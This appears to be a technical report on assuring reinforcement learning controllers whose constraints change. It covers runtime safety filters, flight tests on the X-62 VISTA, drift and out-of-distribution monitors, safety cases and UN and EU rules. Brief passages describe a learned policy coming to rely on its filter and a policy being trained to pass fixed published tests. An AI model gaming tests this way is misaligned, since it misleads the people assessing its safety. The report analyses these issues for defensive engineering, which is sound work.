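If $s_t$ is the simulated state after $t$ seconds, $h$ is the margin to the nearest limit, and $h_b$ is non-negative inside the known safe set, the result is

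$$h_I(s)=\min\Big\{h_b(s_T),\;\min_{0\le t\le T}h(s_t)\Big\},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max\{0,\,h_I(s)\}}$$

The constant $\beta$ determines how close to the limit the system starts to intervene. When $h_I$ reaches zero, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup controller has full control. The simulation has just shown that the backup manoeuvre is safe from that state, so if the model is correct, the aircraft cannot leave the safe set.

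This method suits changing constraints because, as Hobbs and colleagues note in their tutorial, the engineer only has to update the simulation when conditions change, rather than recompute a stored safe set. But longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

The backup manoeuvre for the F-16 was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction was shorter. The model had eight state variables, too many for an ordinary reachability grid. It represented the aircraft as a point mass and left out wind.

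Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Over five flights, Guardrails completed 14 test points while a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot pushed against a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot kept some control throughout. In another, the pilot flew at a geofence, a virtual boundary in the air. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the geofence, and the pilot then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds. The hardest tests combined a geofence, an altitude floor and a g-force limit, and one lasted ten minutes.

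The aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or geofence, but it exceeded the g-force limit. Guardrails kept the commanded force between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured force overshot by a fraction of a g because the real actuators were more complicated than the model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup controller. A larger $\beta$ would make Guardrails take over later and more sharply, while a smaller one would make it take control from the pilot sooner.

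Even if the test points had been independent samples of ordinary flying, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. None of the reported tests changed a limit in mid-flight or used the filter to supervise a learned policy. A hostile pilot is a demanding test of whether the filter can override its primary controller, but it does not show whether a policy could still do its job when the aircraft stopped responding as it did in training.

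Dunlap and colleagues used the filter to supervise reinforcement learning policies in experiments where drones imitated spacecraft. The policies had learned, without safety constraints during training, to inspect another spacecraft. In one experiment, the filter often stepped in to enforce speed limits. The policy kept circling its target and used less simulated fuel, but it no longer inspected every point.

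That run used the simulated spacecraft's position. When Dunlap and colleagues instead gave the policy and the filter the real drone's measured position, noise moved the drone off its expected path and towards a wall, which was not among the first filter's constraints. The laboratory's second filter stopped the drone. A separate test used a conventional controller programmed to steer towards a collision. With measured positions, the spacecraft crossed its 10-metre safety boundary before the filter held it near that distance. All these experiments used fixed constraints.

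### Monitors for other warning signs

A safety filter relies on what it knows about the machine and the constraint. Other monitors can check whether that knowledge is still good.

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs compares what the policy observes with its training data. Checking each input separately is not enough. A 20 mph limit and a motorway may both be common in the data, while a 20 mph limit on a motorway never appears. If $z$ lists the inputs, $\mu$ is their average in training, and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together, a standard measure of unfamiliarity is

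$$D^2=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

A large value is a reason for caution but does not prove danger, and policies also fail in familiar situations, where the value is low.

Another monitor can check whether sources agree on the constraint in force. If the camera reads 30 and the map gives 20, the van can drive at 20 until it resolves the conflict. The monitor should also check that the policy and filter received the same value at the same time. The monitor will miss an error that both sources share, such as when the camera and the map both rely on an outdated sign.

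The system needs a separate check for whether it has left its operational design domain. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) includes such a check in its hazard analysis of a hypothetical flight test. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies one aircraft into formation with another, and a filter prevents collisions and enforces a geofence. A separate monitor hands control to a safety pilot if speed, angle of attack or another quantity leaves its permitted range. For the van, the monitored quantities might include rain, visibility and road type. The alarm has to come early enough for the van to stop before conditions become too bad for the backup controller as well.

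Slow drift is hard to see in any one measurement. Suppose $e_k$ is the shortfall in the van's braking, compared with its model, the $k$-th time it brakes. A cumulative-sum monitor tracks

$$S_k=\max\{0,\;S_{k-1}+e_k-m\}$$

and raises an alarm when $S_k$ passes a threshold. The allowance $m$ keeps small errors from adding up. With $m=0.1$ and a threshold of 1, a steady shortfall of 0.2 metres per second squared triggers the alarm at the eleventh braking. A single shortfall of that size would be lost in the noise.

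### Missed and false alarms

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms. Jäger and colleagues faced this tradeoff when choosing how many waypoints to use to estimate the path's curvature. Using few waypoints tracked bends accurately but triggered needless interventions. For the real robot, they used more waypoints, which filtered out noise but could miss a sharp bend.

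False alarms cause more trouble when the problem is rare. Suppose a monitor checks once a minute whether the van is using the wrong speed limit, which is true in one check out of 10,000. The monitor detects 99% of these errors and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. In a million checks, the results would be:

| | Wrong limit | Right limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

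Only about 1% of the alarms are real. A van that pulled over at every alarm would do so needlessly about once every 100 minutes.

Requiring two alarms in a row helps if the monitor's mistakes on successive checks are independent. It would then catch 98 of the 100 errors and raise only 100 false alarms, so about half its alarms would be real. But successive mistakes often have the same cause, such as glare on the camera, and the second check delays the response. The van could instead slow to the lower of the two possible limits at the first alarm, and pull over only if the alarm persists.

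The right balance between false alarms and late interventions depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues note in their tutorial that an elevator door can reopen for a false alarm with little harm. In contrast, one pilot said that a single needless climb by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots switch it off. Its designers therefore used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery should begin no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

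### The argument for assuring only the filter

If a filter can correct any unsafe command, a developer might not need to assure the policy at all. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which a filter with a conventional backup controller is responsible for safety and a reinforcement learning policy for performance. The argument has five premises:

1. The machine starts in the safe set.
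2. The filter has the right constraints, and they cover every harm that matters.
3. The filter knows the machine's state accurately enough.
4. From every state in the safe set, the filter or backup controller can keep the machine in that set.
5. The corrected command reaches the brakes and motors in time, and the policy cannot bypass the filter.

If all five hold, the machine stays safe whatever the policy does, so a developer could retrain the policy without repeating the safety proof. For a constraint-adaptive policy, the developer would not need to show that the network satisfies the constraint at every value in its range, provided the filter does.

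Shared sensors could weaken this argument. In the proposed flight test, the neural network, the filter and the flight-limit monitor all receive the same position reports. If a report is wrong, all three may fail together. The safety pilot can check the aircraft's position by looking out of the window, but a driverless van has nobody on board to do that.

Suppose the van's policy proposes an unsafe action on 1% of trips, and the filter misses 1% of those actions. If the failures are independent, an unsafe action gets through on one trip in 10,000. If a sensor fault also makes both fail on one trip in 1,000, the total rises to about one trip in 900. Nearly all the remaining risk then comes from the shared sensor, so improving the policy or the filter would hardly reduce it.

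The filter may also have the wrong constraint. Hobbs and colleagues include an incorrectly entered geofence or separation distance in their hazard analysis, and they call for clear units and a check that each value is reasonable. Such a check would reject a pedestrian clearance of 200 metres, but it would probably accept 1.5 metres where the right value is 2.

Even a correct new constraint can leave the machine outside the safe set, violating the assumption that it starts inside. The hazard analysis therefore requires a check that the aircraft is far enough from a new geofence to avoid crossing it. It also assumes that the safety pilot, not the neural network, is flying when the geofence changes. A van on the road cannot hand over to a human driver at every new speed limit, so it needs enough notice of each one.

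The filter may omit some harms. In the proposed flight test, it does not account for the lead aircraft's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engines. A manoeuvre that avoids a collision could put the other aircraft into that turbulence and make it lose control. The analysis leaves this danger to the safety pilot. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a related gap in simulation, where checks on the vehicle's immediate safety did not ensure that it carried out its mission correctly after faulty high-level commands. A preliminary test with a trained reinforcement learning policy led to the same conclusion.

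The filter's own actions can also cause harm. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. For example, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. If the navigation system is faulty, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The hazard analysis also covers faults such as a late command, a mismatch between knots and feet per second, and a filter that finds no safe command. It requires that the filter warn the pilot and that, in some of these cases, control pass to the pilot automatically.

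A policy may also come to rely on its filter. If the filter corrects every dangerous command during training, and the policy loses no reward for proposing one, the policy has little reason to slow down by itself. The danger then depends on how often the filter has to act:

$$\text{violations per hour}=\text{interventions needed per hour}\times\text{chance that one fails}$$

Suppose the filter fails once in 10,000 interventions. A policy that triggers it once every 1,000 hours leads to a violation every 10 million hours, while one that triggers it ten times an hour leads to a violation every 1,000 hours. Retraining the policy can therefore make the van less safe, even if the filter stays the same, because the new policy may trigger the filter more often.

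A weak policy can also score well when the filter is on. In the drone simulations of *Aero-VPA* (2026), six versions of a learned controller all scored between 42.8% and 52.2% with a safety shield. The paper does not establish how much the learned part contributes, and proposes testing the shield with a simple controller that flies towards the goal. For the van, the developer should run the policy in simulation with the filter off, and record how often the filter intervenes when it is on. Penalising interventions during training would discourage the policy from relying on the filter. If interventions become more frequent after an update, the developer should run new tests.

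So the argument justifies weaker assurance requirements for the policy, but not dropping them. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues likewise argues that a more complex primary controller does not make the filter harder to check, but that some confidence in that controller is still needed even with a filter.

### What the fallback has to achieve

Even a perfect filter needs a fallback that brings the machine to a safe state that the machine can maintain until someone intervenes or the policy can safely resume.

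Whether a car is safe after braking to a halt depends on where it stops. Stopping is usually reasonable in a 20 mph street but dangerous in a motorway lane or on a level crossing. If the nearest lay-by is 500 metres ahead, a car at 60 mph needs about 19 seconds to reach it, and longer if it slows down on the way. The backup controller has to steer and monitor the traffic throughout. If a broken camera triggered the fallback, the controller must do this without that camera.

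A walking robot can fall over if somebody cuts its power in mid-step. To stop safely, it has to put a foot where its body will come to rest above it. In a simple model that keeps the body at a constant height $l$, a robot moving at speed $v$ must step this far ahead of its centre of mass:

$$x=v\sqrt{\frac{l}{g}}$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and is moving at 1 metre per second needs to step about 30 centimetres ahead. If a person's foot is in the way, the robot needs another step or a different manoeuvre, such as lowering itself to the ground. The backup controller therefore has to keep the robot balanced and maintain the clearance from people at the same time.

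A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air at all. It can fly in circles over a safe area until its fuel runs low, so its fallback also needs a plan for landing. For a level turn at speed $V$ and bank angle $\phi$, the radius is

$$R=\frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

and the people on board feel a force of $1/\cos\phi$ times their weight. At 200 metres per second, a 60-degree bank gives a radius of 2.4 kilometres and a force of 2 g. If the limit falls to 1.5 g, the tightest permitted turn has a radius of 3.6 kilometres, and the filter has to turn the aircraft away from a geofence much earlier. A filter that still plans for the 2 g turn would start too late.

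The van has the same difficulty when it carries a fragile load. Braking at 6 metres per second squared stops it from 30 mph in 15 metres, but a limit of 2 to protect the load lengthens the stopping distance to 45 metres. The developer has to decide whether the backup controller may exceed the braking limit to protect a pedestrian. If it may, the filter can start braking as late as 15 metres from the pedestrian's clearance, rather than at 45 metres.

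## The safety case and the rules that require one

Deciding whether the van's backup controller may brake harder than a fragile load allows means choosing between two harms. After an accident, somebody will ask who made that choice and on what evidence. The developer records the answer in the safety case, along with the evidence for every other claim about the van. Many countries will also soon require a safety case before approving a driverless vehicle.

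### A safety case for a simulated delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues call their method AMLAS-RL. It adapts AMLAS, an earlier method for assuring components that learn from labelled examples, and their simulated goods vehicle serves as the worked example. The method has six stages:

1. The team describes the vehicle and its surroundings, and sets safety requirements for the learned component. The three for the goods vehicle cover reaching its destination before its energy runs out, time in zones that could damage its load, and collisions.
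2. The team translates these requirements into terms that the machine-learning engineers can use. Here the policy controls the whole vehicle, so the requirements stay the same. The team flags the second and third because they can conflict with reaching the destination.
3. The team plans the data. Reinforcement learning generates its own data, so this stage produces plans for training, internal tests and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot see.
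4. The developers train the policy and test it. It reads 48 range-sensor values and sets the speeds of two wheels.
5. The independent team carries out its verification plan.
6. The team installs the policy in the complete system, tests it there, and logs the sequence of events behind each failure.

The vehicle got as far as stage 5. Its developers had run 1,000 trials with randomly placed objects. The verification team ran 500 more, plus 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour, and a model-checking program calculated the results that this model implies.

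| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Independent tests | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle did not meet the first two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to stage 3. The random trials had not revealed this problem, which is a good reason to have a separate team look for difficult cases.

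Some of the passes are weak evidence. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 58%. If the true rate were 60.2%, showing with 95% confidence that it was above 60% would take about 162,000 trials. The failure near the obstacle is also uncertain, because there were 144 successes in 250 trials (57.6%), six short of the 150 needed to reach 60%.

The requirement on unsafe zones sets a limit for each mission, but the tests compare that limit with an average across missions, which can be within the limit even when a few missions far exceed it.

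The paper's formulas also contain two apparent slips. They assign the number 2 to a collision and 3 to reaching the goal, but the condition for success requires outcome 2 with a probability of at least 0.6, so as written, the vehicle must crash on most missions to succeed. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward collisions. The vehicle reached its goal far more often than it crashed, so the software probably had both right. In a real safety case, though, someone other than the author should check that each formula matches the requirement behind it.

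All these results come from simulation, and Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot. They also describe an earlier safety case for a reinforcement learning component on a small physical car, the Quanser QCar. That work used only three of the original AMLAS stages and began after the component was built.

### When the requirements can vary

Suppose the limit on time in unsafe zones depended on the load, with 40 steps for furniture, 20 for food and 5 for medicine. The policy averages about 15 steps in random trials, and the verification results do not show whether it could get down to 5. The worked example has one fixed value for each requirement, so it does not show what a developer should do when a value can change.

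The table lists four additions that would fill this gap. They are inferences from the evidence on adaptive policies, not part of AMLAS-RL.

| Addition | Stage | Example for the van |
|---|---|---|
| A declared constraint range | 1 | Speed limits of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 mph on dry and wet roads |
| Evidence for each part of the range | 3 and 5 | A separate result for each limit, with no averaging across limits |
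| Evidence for transitions | 2, 3 and 5 | All ten downward changes at the shortest notice claimed, such as 32 metres from 30 to 20 mph |
| A named source for the constraint signal | 1 and 6 | The map supplier and the camera, the maximum age of the map, and what the van does when they disagree |

On a dry road, this gives the team 15 claims to test, one for each limit and one for each downward change. Each claim needs 2,995 simulated trials without a failure, which makes 44,925 trials in total. At the rate in the lorry tests, these would take one computer about 24 days and cost about $700. The constraint signal needs different evidence, such as a survey that compares the map with the signs on the street.

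*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) sets a precedent for treating transitions separately. It proposes a safety argument with four main claims: the system is in a safe configuration, it can change its configuration safely, it can move safely into a fail-safe state if it cannot make that change, and the fail-safe state is itself safe. The paper addresses a system that keeps learning in service, but the structure also suits a policy with fixed parameters. For the van, the claims would cover driving under the 30 mph limit, slowing for the 20 mph street, responding to a sign that appears too late, and waiting at the roadside. Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for the argument to later work.

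### Recording and answering doubts

In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt an argument. It may be evidence that a claim is false, a fault in the supporting evidence, or a gap between that evidence and the claim. All three apply to the claim that the goods vehicle stays within its limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones. The trials near the obstacle suggest that the claim is false there. The simulator may be inaccurate, which would make the trial results wrong. Even an accurate average does not show that each mission stays within the limit.

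For each doubt, the team should record who raised it, which claim it affects, and what evidence would settle it. Bragg and Habli use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which a diamond marks any claim that still needs support. A reviewer can then find the unfinished parts without reading every test report.

The team can answer a doubt with new evidence or a change to the design. It can also narrow the claim, for example by forbidding the vehicle from starting within 0.3 metres of an obstacle, if the operator can enforce that. If some doubt remains, a named person has to accept it and give a reason.

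Adding more easy tests is a bad solution because it can hide poor results near the obstacle. If the team pooled the 250 trials near the obstacle with the 500 random ones, the average time in unsafe zones would be 18.2 steps, and the vehicle would appear to meet the limit.

### When to reopen the argument

A safety case depends on predictions about how the system and its surroundings will behave. Bragg and Habli write that the developer must revisit the argument when those predictions no longer hold. The developer needs to label each piece of evidence with the policy version, constraint values and conditions it covers in order to find which parts of the argument a change affects.

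A new constraint value may need little work if it is within the van's declared range. If the council sets a temporary 25 mph limit, which the range includes, the developer only has to confirm that the map and camera report it correctly. A 5 mph depot limit is outside the range and would require 17,970 more clean trials on dry roads at the same standard, because it adds one new limit and five new downward changes. A "No Overtaking" rule introduces a new requirement, so the team would have to return to stage 1.

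Retraining the policy affects more of the case, even if the constraint range stays the same. A proof for the safety filter may still hold, because it does not depend on the policy. The results for each speed limit, the paired simulator and road tests, and the measured rate of filter interventions apply only to the old policy. The verification team also needs some new tests, because the developers may have trained the new policy on the cases that the old one failed.

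Moving to a new city can invalidate the safety argument even if the policy and the constraint values stay the same. Street lights usually indicate a 30 mph limit in England, but in Wales they have usually indicated 20 mph since September 2023. If a van moved from Bristol to Cardiff and kept using the English rule, it would break the law even though its policy correctly followed the 30 mph limit it was given. The developer would have to re-examine the claim that the van identifies the constraint correctly, along with any evidence that depends on local roads, signs and traffic.

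Experience in service can also show that a claim is wrong. Suppose the safety case claims at most one violation per 1,000 encounters with a lower limit. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of four or more violations in 1,000 independent encounters would be

$$1-e^{-1}\left(1+1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{6}\right)\approx 0.019$$

The developer could therefore decide in advance to reopen the claim at the fourth violation. For a rare limit that the vans have met only 50 times, the expected number of violations is 0.05, and the chance of two is about 0.1%. The developer needs a separate trigger for each limit, because two violations would barely affect the total for the fleet. A single serious violation should reopen the case.

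### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for vehicles that perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain. The two share a technical basis but differ in legal effect, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account written shortly before the vote. UN Regulation No. 185 will be binding in the countries that apply it, and these countries recognise one another's approvals. The agreement behind it includes the EU, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation, now No. 26, is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

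Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, allows countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, but the notice gives a later date for this regulation.

Manufacturers will need a safety management system, the organisation and procedures they use to control safety from development until the vehicle goes out of use, and must have it audited. They must also submit a safety case showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.

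The test methods must also be credible. Two weeks before the vote, a proposed amendment to the Global Technical Regulation added a requirement to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. If the van's simulator did not model ice, the manufacturer would have to disclose this, and the assessor could reject simulated evidence about icy roads.

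The regulation also requires the manufacturer to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", meaning how completely the tests cover the operational design domain (ODD). Foretellix, which sells software for this purpose, quotes the relevant paragraphs in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The quoted paragraphs set no numerical target. GlobalAutoRegs reports that an assessor can ask for variations on the manufacturer's tests, including at or beyond the edge of the declared domain.

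These duties cover part of what a constraint-adaptive policy needs. According to another law firm's account, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the declared domain includes speed limits, so a manufacturer would have to show reasonable coverage of the limits its vehicle may meet. It is less clear whether an assessor would also expect separate evidence for each pedestrian clearance, each limit on braking with a fragile load, and each change between them. A developer who declares the ranges of these clearances and braking limits anyway gives the assessor something definite to test.

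Vehicles must also store data for use after an incident. The amendment to the Global Technical Regulation requires them to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 30 mph, a van covers 94 metres in seven seconds, so the images could miss the last speed-limit sign it passed. A developer should therefore log which limit the van was using, where that value came from, and when it reached the policy and the filter. An investigator would need all of this information to tell whether a violation came from the policy or from its input.

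### Learned and adaptive behaviour in the UN rules

The rules apply to learned driving systems as to any other. GlobalAutoRegs' draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a technology-neutral basis for comparison. Manufacturers choose how to apply it and must explain their choice.

Specific requirements for learned systems are still under discussion. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining the issues raised by end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns include the difficulty of seeing how such a model reaches a decision, reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. Japan plans to identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements, and then consider amendments. The proposal concerns how a system is built, and a policy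 that follows a changing constraint could be part of either an end-to-end system or a modular one.

The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's procedures for data, training, testing and updates. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need to reapprove a vehicle after each model update. This would save a lot of work because developers update their models often. But Waymo's school-bus fault began with a routine software release, so the manufacturer would have to detect that kind of change through its own procedures, without an outside assessor. The developer would still have to reopen its safety case even if the law required no new approval.

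### Reporting from service

After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report significant safety events to the authorities. Crashes give warning only after the harm has occurred, so Bragg and Habli argue for leading indicators, which show that a system is moving towards danger before anyone gets hurt.

The European Commission has tested some of these measures on recordings of ordinary driving that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. These results come from human drivers, and neither measure takes account of which constraint applies. For example, a pass at 1.6 metres might be acceptable for a cyclist but too close for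 a pedestrian.

For a constraint-adaptive policy, the manufacturer should therefore also count violations and encounters separately for each constraint value. It should also record filter interventions and disagreements between the map and the camera, because a rise in either could indicate a problem before any violation occurs.

The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving. It does have an incident reporting scheme for automated driving and advanced driver assistance, which NHTSA sought to renew in 2026 with simpler requirements and more focus on safety-critical information. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on compliance with laws that differ between jurisdictions. The public can comment on the guidance until at least 31 July 2027.

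### Robots and EU law

Factory and warehouse robots in the EU will come under the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 when it replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The manufacturer must assess the risks and keep technical documents that show how the machine meets the safety requirements, though the regulation does not require a safety case by that name.

Many manufacturers can make this assessment themselves, but the regulation requires an independent body to make it for a short list of products. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and such systems built into a machine to carry out a safety function. A safety function is one whose failure could endanger somebody, such as stopping a robot arm when a person comes too close.

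The requirements for control systems are relevant to any machine with changing constraints. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. In practice, those limits would have to include the declared constraint range. An operator could choose a clearance within the range, but the software would have to reject one outside it. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space and record data about its safety-related decisions.

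The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a policy that stopped learning before it left the factory. The natural reading is that it does not, because such a policy responds to a new limit by applying the same rule to a different input, as a thermostat does when its temperature setting changes. The manufacturer can therefore test the rule that will run on the machine.

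A policy with fixed parameters might still count as self-evolving. Its behaviour comes from machine learning, and a fixed network can be just as hard to inspect as one that keeps changing. The word "partially" also allows a broader reading. Some policies use their recent experience as an input, so their behaviour can change over a working day although their parameters stay the same. The case for calling those policies self-evolving is stronger than for a policy that receives only a speed limit or a clearance.

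A manufacturer can partly avoid the question by giving the safety function to a conventional filter, but if the filter relies on a learned certificate, the question applies to it too. A manufacturer in doubt should ask an independent assessment body early, because the answer determines how the machine reaches the market.

Industrial robots already work with at least one constraint that changes continuously. ISO 10218, their main international safety standard, has had a new edition since 2025, with one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. One of the methods it covers, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to keep far enough from people that it can stop before contact. In simplified form, the distance is

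$$S=v_h(t_r+t_s)+v_r t_r+d_s+C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. The robot takes $t_r$ to react and then $t_s$ to stop, during which it travels $d_s$. The allowance $C$ covers measurement errors and how far a person can reach before the sensors detect them.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the allowance is 0.2 metres. The robot must stay 0.88 metres away when moving at 1 metre per second, but only 0.47 metres away at 0.25 metres per second. A learned policy could take this changing distance as an input and slow down early, while a separate safety controller enforced the distance. The calculation is the same whatever kind of controller moves the arm, but a learned policy might change how often the safety controller has to stop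 the arm.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to road vehicles, but the EU is to take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

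### Outcome-based rules and fixed tests

The UN rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group described them this way in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such rules state the result a manufacturer must achieve and let the manufacturer choose what evidence to provide.

A safety case has clear advantages over fixed tests for constraint-adaptive policies. A regulator cannot write a separate track test for each of the van's 625 combinations of constraint values, let alone for the changes between them. If it published tests for only a few combinations, a developer could train the policy to pass those and learn little about how it behaves under the rest. Fixed tests also become outdated. A test written when vehicles had only one speed setting would not check how long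 a new limit takes to reach the policy. A safety case can address each of these problems as soon as somebody identifies it.

One argument for fixed tests is that a failed brake test is much harder to explain away than a flaw in a safety case. The manufacturer writes the safety case and knows far more about the vehicle than the assessor does, and a long, well-organised document can still be wrong. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people who produced it had generally assumed the aircraft was safe.

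Fixed tests are also the same for every manufacturer, whereas the UN rules let two companies choose different measures of coverage, and assessors may interpret "reasonable" coverage differently. The UK has identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that have no corresponding requirement. Official guidance from November 2026 is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China is writing more detailed national rules based on the UN text.

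If the authority has enough expertise, time and access to data to challenge a manufacturer's argument, a safety case can reveal problems that no standard test would include. Otherwise, the safety case can go without proper scrutiny from outside the company, and a few compulsory tests would protect the public better.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's documents and an assessment of its safety management system. For a constraint-adaptive policy, an authority could make some tests compulsory for every vehicle, such as stopping for a school bus where the law requires it. It could then choose other constraint values at random on the day of the test, so that the developer could not prepare for them individually. If a policy always failed at 5% of the combinations in its declared range, testing 20 random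 combinations would have a 64% chance of finding a failure, and testing 59 would have a 95% chance.
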